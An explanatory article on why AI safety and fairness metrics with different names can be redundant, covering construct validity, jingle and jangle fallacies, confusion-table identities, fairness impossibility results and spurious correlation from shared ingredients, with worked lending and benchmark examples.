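# Redundancy among AI safety and fairness metrics

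## How can two metrics with different names measure the same thing?

Developers, regulators and outside researchers judge AI systems largely by metrics, which are rules that turn a system's recorded behaviour into a number. One metric might give the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses, and another the gap between a lending model's error rates for men and for women. Researchers keep publishing new metrics, usually under new names, but a metric with a new name doesn't always measure a new property. Two metrics can agree about every system because one formula is a rearrangement of the other, or because the same software graded both tests. Agreement for either reason is not evidence that the scores reflect a real trait such as honesty or bias.

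A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with the metric that scores them. GSM8K, for example, pairs grade-school math word problems with an "exact match" metric, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes both parts from what the benchmark is meant to measure, which is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Reasoning is a construct, a property that a metric is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly.

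In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish constructs from directly measurable criteria, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. If a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, concluding that it can also do the textbook questions is a fairly small step, but concluding that it reasons like a human expert is a much larger one. Psychologists call the evidence for that larger step construct validity. A committee of the American Psychological Association coined the term in the early 1950s, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained it at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

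### Correlation across a set of models

To check whether two metrics agree, researchers usually score several models, called the model panel, on both and compute a correlation. Here is an invented panel of five models, with one metric for plainly harmful requests and one for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Jailbreaks resisted (%) |
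|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 12 |
| C | 70 | 16 |
| D | 80 | 30 |
| E | 90 | 82 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. For each model, take the distance of each score from its column's average (70 and 30 here), multiply the two distances, and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' summed squared distances:

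r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 1620 / √(1000 × 3624) ≈ 0.85

A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The result here is below 1 because model E is far ahead of the other models on jailbreaks.

Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks instead of scores. Both metrics put the models in the order A, B, C, D, E, so their Spearman correlation is 1. Swapping the jailbreak scores of D and E would lower it to 0.9, while the Pearson correlation would fall to 0.58. Two metrics with different definitions are empirically redundant if they rank the tested systems in nearly the same order. Spearman is the natural statistic for this kind of redundancy because it compares order.

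Subtracting ten points from every jailbreak score doesn't change the jailbreak metric's Pearson or Spearman correlation with another metric. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn about this property of Pearson correlation in *The Proxy Presumption*. But the subtraction could change which models a developer releases if the developer requires a score above 80. A high correlation can also arise by chance when few models are tested. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those orders have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 with any given ranking, so two unrelated metrics would look that similar about 4% of the time.

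### The confusion table

Most fairness metrics start from four counts. Suppose a bank's software predicts which of 100 applicants from one group will repay a loan, and the bank lends to all of them anyway, so it learns every outcome. A "positive" is a repayment.

| | Predicted to repay | Predicted to default |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Defaulted | 10 false positives | 40 true negatives |

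The standard rates divide one part of this confusion table by another. Most of the definitions below appear in *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning.

| Rate | Question | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Of those who repaid, how many did the software approve? | 40/50 = 0.8 |
| False negative rate | Of those who repaid, how many did it reject? | 10/50 = 0.2 |
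| False positive rate | Of those who defaulted, how many did it approve? | 10/50 = 0.2 |
| Precision | Of those it approved, how many repaid? | 40/50 = 0.8 |
| Selection rate | Of all applicants, how many did it approve? | 50/100 = 0.5 |

A fairness metric typically compares one of these rates between two groups.

The true positive rate and precision are both 0.8, and the two error rates are both 0.2, but these matches are coincidences of an example in which the software makes equally many mistakes of each kind. If it approved ten more of the people who defaulted, the true positive rate would stay at 0.8, but precision would fall to 40/60, or 0.67, and the false positive rate would double to 0.4. By contrast, the true positive and false negative rates add up to 1 in every possible table, because everyone who repaid was either approved or rejected. We therefore need the metrics' definitions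 to tell whether a relationship always holds or is a coincidence of one dataset.

### Jingle and jangle

In psychology, the jangle fallacy is the mistake of assuming that two measures differ because they have different names. Truman Kelley introduced the term in 1927, with "intelligence" and "achievement" as the example. The opposite mistake, assuming that two measures are the same because they share a name, is called the jingle fallacy. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) trace it to Edward Thorndike in 1904 in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*.

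Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give examples from personality tests. Different researchers can use a questionnaire item like "I finish whatever I begin" to measure "grit" or "conscientiousness". By contrast, the single label "orderliness" covers both "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything", which sound like spontaneity and untidiness. Wulff and Mata also cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in one psychology database, most of them rarely used.

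Fairness research has an example of jangle, where one thing goes by two names. A classifier satisfies "equalized odds" if its true positive rate and false positive rate are each the same for both groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that Alexandra Chouldechova calls this requirement "error rate balance". In that paper's example, the two groups have true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4, a gap of 0.3. Their false negative rates are one minus these, or 0.3 and 0.6, so the gap is again 0.3. An auditor who reported the two gaps as separate findings would be counting the same difference twice.

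BBQ is a question-answering benchmark for social bias, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. If BBQ accuracy really is a reasoning score, it is an example of both the jingle fallacy, because it shares the name "bias" with tests that measure something else, and the jangle fallacy, because it has a different name from tests that measure the same thing.

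A weak correlation between two benchmarks that share a label does not prove that either is broken. "Bias" may be broad enough that the two cover different and equally legitimate parts of it. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, argues that organizational psychology has worried too much about jangle and too little about jingle, partly because standard statistics detect redundancy so easily. Hartman worries that researchers then merge constructs whose differences mattered. Anyone who prunes AI metrics by correlation alone could make the same mistake.

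### Why two metrics agree

A high correlation between two metrics has at least four possible explanations, and they differ greatly in what they are worth as evidence.

Two metrics with different names may have equivalent formulas, meaning that anyone can compute each metric from the other alone. For example, the true positive rate and the false negative rate always sum to 1, so their correlation is −1 on any set of models whose scores vary, however well the models perform. Measuring this correlation adds no information because it follows from the definitions.

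Two metrics can also share part of their calculation without being equivalent. The true positive rate and precision both have the number of true positives as their numerator. If the bank's software correctly approves five more of the people who repaid and changes nothing else, the true positive rate rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and precision from 0.80 to 0.82. Precision still carries some information of its own, as the ten extra approvals showed earlier, but part of any correlation between the two comes from the shared numerator. Benchmarks can also share test items. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the language-model benchmarks they reviewed reused data from existing benchmarks, and 7.7% took their tasks only from another benchmark. A shared question with a wrong answer key will lower the same models' scores on both benchmarks.

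A shared scoring method is harder to spot, because the items and formulas can be entirely different. Many safety benchmarks use a language model as a judge to rate or classify another model's answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested such judges with superficial text features unrelated to safety and found that these features influenced their verdicts. One of its examples is a conspiracy claim about the skies with a bare source reference attached. Suppose an honesty benchmark and a harmlessness benchmark use the same judge, which gives higher scores to answers that end with a reference. Models that often add references will do well on both, and the two scores will correlate even if honesty and harmlessness are unrelated. Psychologists call this a method effect, meaning similarity between scores that comes from a shared test format or judge. Desai and colleagues found cases in which AI benchmarks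 with a common design, such as the same score format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept.

The remaining explanation is that the metrics measure the same property independently. Suppose experts who have never seen a refusal benchmark write their own harmful requests, put them to the same models and grade the replies by hand. The two measurements share no items, formula or grader. If they still rank the models in much the same order, a real difference in how the models handle harmful requests becomes a good explanation. Such agreement between independent measures of the same construct is evidence of convergent validity, a term that doesn't cover agreement caused by shared items, formulas or graders.

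Separate graders can still have the same prejudice. Li and colleagues point out that software for detecting toxic language might match human ratings well only because both mark African American English as toxic. Comparing a metric with expert grades can therefore rule out a shared formula or a shared judge as the reason they agree, but not a shared mistake. Researchers also want discriminant validity, which is evidence that measures of different constructs can be told apart. Psychologists have developed formal tests for it.

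Independent checks are rare. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed computational measures of abstract social concepts. They judged that one paper fully established convergent validity, twelve did so partially and four did not at all. The partial evidence was often a comparison with related proxies, which may well share the tested measure's weaknesses. None of the papers fully established discriminant validity. Li and colleagues call the underlying habit "measurement by renaming", in which researchers take a convenient quantity, most often the similarity between two texts' numerical representations, and label it "novelty", "creativity" or "bias".

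### What the confusion costs

The obvious problem is that such metrics can seem to confirm each other when they don't. If two benchmarks use the judge that is lenient towards references, a developer can raise both scores by training a chatbot to add references to its answers. The developer might then report in the release notes that two separate safety tests show improvement, though the chatbot may be no more honest and no less harmful than before. A third benchmark with the same judge would make the evidence look stronger without strengthening it.

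Redundancy also distorts averages, though less visibly. A safety index that averages an honesty score with two versions of one refusal score gives refusal two thirds of the weight, though nobody decided that refusal was twice as important as honesty. Such scores can have legal effects. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers of models in the higher-risk class have considerably more obligations.

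Benchmark authors could catch many of these problems early by defining their construct and comparing their new test with the old ones. Bean and colleagues studied how often they do this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and selected 445 that introduced or substantially modified a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts then coded each paper.

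About a fifth of the papers (21.8%) didn't define what they were measuring. Among those that did, 47.8% defined something contested, with many possible definitions or no clear one. So at most around four in ten benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. Alignment benchmarks, the group closest to safety, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness". 61.2% of the benchmarks also treated their target as a composite of several abilities. Jingle can easily arise in these cases, because two tests of the same composite can sample different parts of it and have little in common beyond the label.

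Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even by a low standard that accepted, for instance, a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Just 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena. From the other papers, a reader could not tell whether the new benchmark ranked models any differently from existing ones.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and companies publish many of the most important safety tests. Still, the coding errors would have to be very large for the 35.2% figure to be consistent with a field that routinely checks its new metrics against its old ones.

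## When does one metric follow from another by arithmetic?

If the definition of one metric fixes the value of another, the two will agree on every system, and you can check for this with algebra, without any data. The dependence ranges from metrics that are the same number under two names to metrics that only limit each other's values. A second group of 100 loan applicants is enough to show the whole range. Group 1 below is the group from the confusion table above.

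| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (repaid, approved) | 40 | 18 |
| False negatives (repaid, rejected) | 10 | 12 |
| False positives (defaulted, approved) | 10 | 14 |
| True negatives (defaulted, rejected) | 40 | 56 |

The base rate in the next table is the share of each group that repaid, whatever the software predicted. Each gap is group 2's value minus group 1's.

| Rate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
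|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| False negative rate | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| Error rate (all mistakes) | 0.20 | 0.26 | +0.06 |

### Complements

The true positive and false negative rates always add up to 1, so their gaps between groups are equal in size and opposite in sign, here −0.20 and +0.20. Lists of fairness metrics often contain both gaps. AIF360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, labels its "equal opportunity difference" as an alias of the true positive rate difference, but it lists the false negative rate difference as a separate metric with no such note. Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) wrote out formulas for 16 fairness notions and included two such pairs. One is equal opportunity and the false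 negative rate difference. The other is predictive parity, which compares precision, and the "discovery difference", which compares the share of approved applicants who default. That share is one minus precision, so both gaps have size 0.24 in the example. At most 14 of the 16 notions can therefore provide distinct information.

An identity like this can also expose mistakes in published results. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) computed 30 fairness metrics on seven datasets. For a plain logistic regression on German credit records, the median true positive gap was −0.077 and the median false negative gap was +0.077. The paper counts any gap between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair, so the two metrics must get the same verdict. Yet it lists the first as fair and the second as unfair on this dataset, so one of those entries must be wrong.

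Majumder and colleagues argue that formulas are a poor guide to how metrics behave on data. They are right that metrics with dissimilar formulas can move together, but that is no reason to doubt an exact identity. In one example they write the true positive rate as one minus the false positive rate, when it is one minus the false negative rate. Their version happens to give the correct value in group 1, since 0.8 = 1 − 0.2, but in group 2 it gives 0.8 when the true positive rate is 0.6.

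In safety testing, robustness score and attack success rate are complements if the judge must mark every reply as either a success or a failure for the attacker. Under that rule, Model D in the invented panel above resisted 30% of jailbreaks, so its attack success rate was 70%. If the judge could also answer "unclear" and did so for 10% of replies, the model might have 30% resisted and 60% successful. Another model could then have the same attack success rate but a different robustness score. Whether the two metrics are duplicates therefore depends on how the evaluators treat unclear replies.

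### Rescaled metrics

Two metrics are also equivalent if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. They always rank systems in the same order, so their Spearman correlation is 1, but their Pearson correlation can be lower if the function is curved.

In AIF360, the coefficient of variation follows by arithmetic from the generalized entropy index when the index's exponent is set to 2. The index is a measure of inequality from economics, and the coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues note in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) that the index with this exponent is half the squared coefficient of variation. The coefficient of variation is therefore √(2 × index), so an index of 0.10 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.45.

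AIF360 used to compute 2 × √index, which gives 0.63 for the same index. The old values were too large by a factor of √2, or about 41%, but no ranking changed, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order. The AIF360 (2022) release notes for version 0.5.0 list a fix, and the current documentation has the correct formula.

The choice of cutoff matters much more. Majumder and colleagues used the old formula and applied the same limit of 0.1 to both metrics. On heart-disease data, the median was 0.091 for the index and 0.602 for the coefficient of variation, so the result was "fair" on the index and "unfair" on the coefficient. They report split verdicts like this on five of the seven datasets. But each metric can be calculated from the other, and a limit of 0.1 on the index corresponds to a limit of 0.63 on the old coefficient. With those limits, the two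 metrics would always have given the same verdict. Some of the disagreement that Majumder and colleagues report among fairness metrics therefore comes from their choice of cutoffs.

### The same ideal but a different order

The selection-rate difference in the example is 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18, and the selection-rate ratio is 0.32/0.50 = 0.64. The difference is 0 exactly when the ratio is 1, as long as the software approves someone in group 1. The same systems therefore count as perfectly fair under both metrics, but the metrics can rank two unfair systems differently, as two more invented lenders show.

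| Lender | Selection rate, group 1 | Selection rate, group 2 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.32 | −0.18 | 0.64 |
| Strict | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Generous | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.83 |

The strict lender is the fairest of the three by the difference and the least fair by the ratio. Majumder and colleagues accept differences within 0.1 of zero and ratios from 0.8 to 1.2. By those limits, the strict lender passes on the difference and fails on the ratio, while the generous lender does the opposite. On a real student-performance dataset, Majumder and colleagues list the same model as fair by the difference and unfair by the ratio.

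The difference between two groups' approval rates gives the number of extra approvals per hundred applicants, and the ratio compares the chances of an applicant from one group with those of an applicant from the other. Neither metric is a rescaling of the other, so dropping one loses information. US employment lawyers may care more about the ratio because of an "80% rule", under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's.

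### One-way entailment

In one-way entailment, satisfying one metric guarantees that another is satisfied, but the reverse doesn't hold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines a well-known pair of metrics related in this way. Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, for example, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. A system that satisfies equalized odds therefore also satisfies equal opportunity.

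The reverse does not hold, because software can satisfy equal opportunity and still violate equalized odds. If group 2 instead has 24 true positives, 6 false negatives, 21 false positives and 49 true negatives, its true positive rate is 24/30 = 0.8, the same as in group 1, so the software satisfies equal opportunity. But group 2's false positive rate is 21/70 = 0.3, compared with 0.2 in group 1, so the software violates equalized odds.

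Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, while equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. An auditor who finds that equalized odds holds can therefore skip the test for equal opportunity, but one who finds a violation can't, since the groups might differ only in their false positive rates. The same logic applies when equalized odds holds approximately, if the auditor picks a suitable metric. AIF360's "equalized odds difference" is the larger of the absolute gaps in the two rates, so if it is 0.05, the true positive gap is at most 0.05.

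### An individual-fairness index built from two error shares

The generalized entropy index is an example of a metric that depends on much simpler quantities without appearing to. Pass-or-fail definitions of fairness don't show which of two unfair algorithms is more unfair. To compare them, Speicher and colleagues proposed treating each decision as a benefit and measuring how unequally those benefits are distributed, as economists do with income.

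For individual fairness, they wanted people who deserve similar outcomes to receive similar outcomes. They define a person's benefit as

b = ŷ − y + 1

where ŷ is 1 if the software approves the person and 0 if not, and y is 1 if the person repays and 0 if not. A wrongly rejected applicant gets a benefit of 0, a correctly judged applicant gets 1, and a wrongly approved applicant gets 2. With exponent 2, the index for n people with mean benefit μ is

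E = (1/2n) Σ [(b/μ)² − 1]

The benefit takes only three values, so the sum depends only on how many people have each one. Let f be false positives as a share of all applicants and m be false negatives as a share of all applicants. These differ from the false positive and false negative rates, which divide by defaulters and repayers. The mean benefit is then

μ = 2f + (1 − f − m) = 1 + f − m

and the mean of the squared benefits is

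4f + (1 − f − m) = 1 + 3f − m

Putting both into the formula gives

E = ½ [(1 + 3f − m)/(1 + f − m)² − 1]

So f and m determine the index completely. It becomes easier to read with the error rate e = f + m and the imbalance d = f − m:

E = (e − d²) / [2(1 + d)²]

If the software makes the same number of mistakes of each kind, then d = 0 and the index is exactly half the error rate. Group 1, for example, has an error rate of 0.20 and an index of 0.10. The same is true of both classifiers in Speicher and colleagues' introductory example, which have error rates of 0.4 and 0.6 and indices of 0.2 and 0.3.

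The index doesn't depend on who receives the wrong decisions. The two groups together have 24 false positives and 22 false negatives among 200 applicants, so f = 0.12, m = 0.11 and the index is about 0.113. If all 22 wrongly rejected applicants belonged to group 2, the true positive rate would be 1 in group 1 and 8/30 = 0.27 in group 2. The gap would widen from −0.20 to −0.73, but the index would stay at 0.113.

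Speicher and colleagues call this property anonymity and treat it as an axiom that a measure of inequality shouldn't depend on who receives which benefit. An older approach to individual fairness asks whether people with similar features get similar decisions, which requires someone to define "similar". They also object that a system could pass that test by releasing every defendant before trial, whatever each deserved. Their index avoids both problems by comparing each decision with what actually happened.

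The index can also rank classifiers differently from accuracy. Take 100 applicants with identical records, of whom 30 will repay. Rejecting everyone is 70% accurate and gives an index of 0.214, while approving everyone is 30% accurate and gives 0.036. Speicher and colleagues generalize this case to prove that the classifier with the lowest index can be far less accurate than the best available one. They also trained three classifiers on records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The accuracies were 65%, 66% and 67%, and the indices were 0.134, 0.145 and 0.151, so the most accurate classifier had the worst index. The differences are small, but if the index were half the error rate, the order would be reversed.

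The index differs from accuracy because it penalizes wrongful rejections more than wrongful approvals. At an error rate of 20%, it is 0.125 if every mistake is a rejection and 0.056 if every mistake is an approval. This weighting may be a sensible judgment about harm to applicants, but it comes from setting the benefits at 0, 1 and 2, and Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that other contexts may call for other values.

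The index also has the advantage of splitting exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Reducing only the between-group part can increase the within-group part, and Speicher and colleagues found cases in which this increased the total. With these benefits, however, the between-group part can miss a large gap between groups. The mean benefit is nearly equal, at 1.00 in group 1 and 1.02 in group 2, because group 2's extra approvals of defaulters offset its extra rejections of repayers. The between-group part is therefore only about 0.00005 of the total 0.113, even though group 2's repayers are twice as likely to be rejected as group 1's. Speicher and colleagues also supply other benefit functions for group fairness, and the one for false negatives would detect this gap.

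The index reasonably combines two kinds of mistake into one number, but it adds no information to an audit that already reports both. The imbalance d also equals the selection rate minus the base rate, so on a fixed test set the error rate and the selection rate determine the index. The Theil index, which AIF360 lists separately, uses the same benefits with exponent 1 and depends on the same two shares.

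### Three rates that fix a fourth

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an identity that connects the false positive rate, the false negative rate, precision (PPV) and the base rate p. The derivation takes three steps for a group of n people.

Of the pn people who repay, the software approves a share 1 − FNR, so

TP = pn(1 − FNR)

Precision is TP/(TP + FP). Solving for the false positives gives

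FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate divides these by the (1 − p)n people who default. Substituting the first two lines and cancelling n gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The right-hand side is 1 × 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group 1 and 3/7 × 7/9 × 0.6 = 0.2 for group 2, and both values match the table.

Any three of these four quantities normally determine the fourth. No two are equivalent, so correlations computed one pair at a time could easily miss the relationship. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) starts from the similar fact that three out of four such statistics fix all the proportions in a confusion table, and concludes that auditors should compare the whole distribution across groups.

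### Requirements that cannot all hold

Chouldechova's identity can make metrics conflict as well as agree. Suppose a regulator wants the software to treat group 2 as it treats group 1, with precision 0.8, a false negative rate of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 0.2. The first two requirements give group 2 a table with 24 true positives, 6 false negatives and 6 false positives. The remaining 64 people are true negatives, so the false positive rate is 6/70, or about 0.09. The regulator can't also get 0.2, because the identity determines the false positive rate from the base rate, precision and false negative rate, and only the base rate differs between the groups.

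A public dispute about COMPAS centered on this point. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, meaning that it had equal precision. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable at any cutoff with equal precision because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. If precision and false negative rates are equal across the groups, the identity makes the false positive rate for black defendants (0.51/0.49)/(0.39/0.61) ≈ 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

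Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020) show in *FACT* that a classifier can have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups only if the base rates are equal, it has no false positives, or it has no true positives. A classifier with no false positives is rare on difficult prediction tasks, and one with no true positives is useless in practice.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for systems that output a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for people who turn out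 negative. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

Another conflict takes one line to derive. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same true positive rate, false positive rate and selection rate, then subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

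(p₁ − p₂)(TPR − FPR) = 0

When groups have different base rates, a classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and equal selection rates only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. An auditor who demands both of lending software is therefore asking, perhaps without realizing it, for software that approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which makes it useless for choosing borrowers.

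These theorems don't imply that the metrics are negatively correlated across real models. A more accurate model can shrink all the gaps at once, and perfect prediction removes every error-rate gap. A loose tolerance can also hide the conflict. With the COMPAS base rates, false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.12 are compatible with equal precision and equal false negative rates, and the gap of 0.08 would pass a limit of 0.1. If the higher rate were 0.40, the lower would have to be about 0.25, and the gap of about 0.15 would fail.

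### How many independent metrics can one table hold?

Two confusion tables have eight cells. Dividing each cell by the total number of people gives eight proportions that add up to 1, so seven of them determine the eighth. Hardt and colleagues call a fairness measure "oblivious" if it depends only on these proportions and not on people's features or the workings of the model.

With seven free numbers, at most seven metrics can be functionally independent, meaning that none is a function of the others. On a map, two coordinates fix a position, so they also determine any third measurement, such as the distance to a lighthouse. Likewise, given seven independent metrics, small changes in any eighth follow from changes in those seven.

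The count holds only if the metrics are smooth, meaning that they change gradually with the proportions and have well-defined slopes. Otherwise, one could build two independent "metrics" from the odd and even decimal digits of a single proportion. Ordinary fairness metrics are smooth except at isolated places, such as where an absolute gap or a denominator is zero.

The limit is usually lower than seven. Metrics that only compare rates within groups ignore how large one group is relative to the other, which leaves six free numbers. On a fixed test set, the number of people in each group and the number who repaid are also fixed, as Kim and colleagues assume. Only four free numbers remain, namely each group's true positive rate and false positive rate. For example, group 2 has 30 repayers and 70 defaulters, so its precision is

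(30 × 0.6) / (30 × 0.6 + 70 × 0.2) = 18/32

At most four of the 16 notions that Anahideh and colleagues list can therefore be functionally independent on any one test set.

The same counting argument applies to a chatbot benchmark with a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, where a judge marks every reply as a refusal or an answer. Only the refusal rate on harmful prompts and the refusal rate on harmless prompts can vary independently. These two rates determine accuracy, precision and any other score computed from the four counts of refusals and answers on each type of prompt.

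A useful report may still need more than four fairness metrics. A precision gap, for example, follows from the four rates and the base rates together, but few readers would work it out in their heads, and it doesn't duplicate any single rate. The limit also doesn't cover metrics that use information outside the table, such as AIF360's "consistency" metric, which needs people's features to check whether similar people have similar labels. How many distinct patterns fairness metrics show on real data is an empirical question.

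### Searching for a counterexample

Two tables with the same value of metric X but different values of metric Y are enough to prove that X does not determine Y. Looking for such a pair can settle many of these questions without a derivation.

The easiest way to show that metric X doesn't determine metric Y is to change only cells that X doesn't use and check whether Y changes. The true positive gap uses only people who repaid, so moving seven defaulters in the original group 2 from rejected to approved leaves it at −0.20. The group now has 21 false positives and 49 true negatives, and the false positive gap rises from 0 to 0.10. The first gap therefore doesn't determine the second. A tester should then swap X and Y and repeat the test, because two metrics are equivalent only if each determines the other.

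To show that one pass-or-fail requirement does not follow from another, it is enough to find one table that satisfies the other and violates it. AIF360's "average odds difference" averages the true positive gap and the false positive gap with their signs, and according to the documentation a value of 0 indicates equality of odds. If group 2 keeps its original 18 true positives and 12 false negatives but has 28 false positives and 42 true negatives, the gaps are −0.20 and +0.20. Their average is 0, yet neither rate is equal across the groups. Equalized odds entails an average of 0, but the converse is false. The toolkit's version with absolute values gives 0.20 for the same tables, and it is 0 only if both gaps are.

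If hand-made changes don't produce a counterexample, a computer can try every possible table. With 50 repayers and 50 defaulters in group 1 and 30 and 70 in group 2, there are 51 × 51 × 31 × 71 = 5,724,801 tables, few enough for an ordinary laptop to check. If none of them is a counterexample, the relationship holds for that test set, but it may still fail on others. For example, the selection rate and the imbalance d differ by a constant on any one test set, since d is the selection rate minus the base rate. But two test sets with different base rates can have the same selection rate and different values of d.

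For larger test sets, a random search for counterexamples is more practical, but a search that finds none only suggests that a relationship holds, and proving it requires algebra. A counterexample proves that one metric does not follow from the other by arithmetic, though it may be a table that no real model would produce. The two metrics can still be strongly correlated across real models, partly because their formulas share some counts.

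## How much correlation can shared ingredients produce on their own?

Metrics that share some but not all of their ingredients can correlate strongly even when nothing else connects them. Simple formulas often give the size of this built-in correlation. The four invented models below have scores on three safety tests. Index 1 averages refusal with honesty, and index 2 averages refusal with privacy.

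| Model | Refusal | Honesty | Privacy | Index 1 | Index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Every pair of tests in this panel has a correlation of exactly 0. Yet the two indices correlate at 0.5 with each other, and refusal correlates at 0.71 with each index, only because both indices contain refusal.

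### Sums and averages

If you divide each sum in the Pearson formula by the number of models, the numerator becomes the covariance of the two metrics, and the sums under the square root become their variances (each metric's covariance with itself).

Suppose A and B are independent components with the same variance σ², and let S = A + B. A has covariance σ² with itself and 0 with B, so its covariance with S is σ². The variance of S is 2σ². The part-whole correlation is therefore

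corr(A, S) = σ² / √(σ² × 2σ²) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

Averaging the components instead of adding them halves S, which doesn't change the correlation. With k components, each has a correlation of 1/√k with the total, so one test out of ten still has a correlation of 0.32 with the overall score.

Now take two averages of k components each, with m components in common. Only the common components contribute to the covariance, which is mσ²/k², and each average has variance σ²/k. Dividing one by the other gives

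corr = m/k

Two leaderboards that each average ten tests, six of them the same, would correlate at 0.6 even if all the tests were unrelated.

The formulas change if some components vary more than others. If refusal scores have twice the standard deviation of honesty and privacy scores, the correlation between the two indices is

σ_R² / √[(σ_R² + σ_H²)(σ_R² + σ_P²)] = 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.8

Refusal has half the weight in each index on paper, but it now accounts for 80% of the variance.

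### Ratios with a common denominator

Dividing by a shared quantity has a similar effect, as the statistician Karl Pearson showed in 1897 when writing about measurements of organs. If x, y and z are unrelated but vary equally in relative terms, x/z and y/z have a correlation of about 0.5. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the example of someone who measures three bones of the human skeleton and groups the measurements in threes at random. Ratios with a common denominator will still correlate, even though the bones in a group may come from different people.

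The reason is that when z is 5% above its average, both ratios are about 5% lower than they would otherwise be. For small variations, the relative deviation of x/z is roughly that of x minus that of z. Both ratios therefore contain the deviation of z, just as both indices contain refusal. The formula is the same, with the coefficient of variation v in place of the standard deviation:

corr(x/z, y/z) ≈ v_z² / √[(v_x² + v_z²)(v_y² + v_z²)]

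This correlation equals 0.5 when all three coefficients of variation are the same. Suppose an auditor counts insults and privacy leaks per 100 words of a chatbot's replies. If the two counts each vary by 10% across models, reply length varies by 20%, and all three are unrelated, the two rates will correlate at about 0.8. But if longer replies contain proportionally more of both, dividing by length removes a correlation instead of creating one.

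Pearson called the result "spurious correlation". A later term is "mathematical coupling", which Tu (2016) uses in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* for any case where one of two correlated variables contains all or part of the other, directly or indirectly.

### Why zero is the wrong baseline

Standard significance tests measure how surprising a correlation would be if the true value were zero. For coupled metrics, the result can be badly misleading. Tu reanalysed data on 47 gum lesions that surgeons had treated to make the pockets around the teeth shallower. Initial depth had a correlation of 0.354 with the percentage reduction in depth. This differs significantly from zero (p = 0.015), which suggests that deeper pockets improved by a larger percentage.

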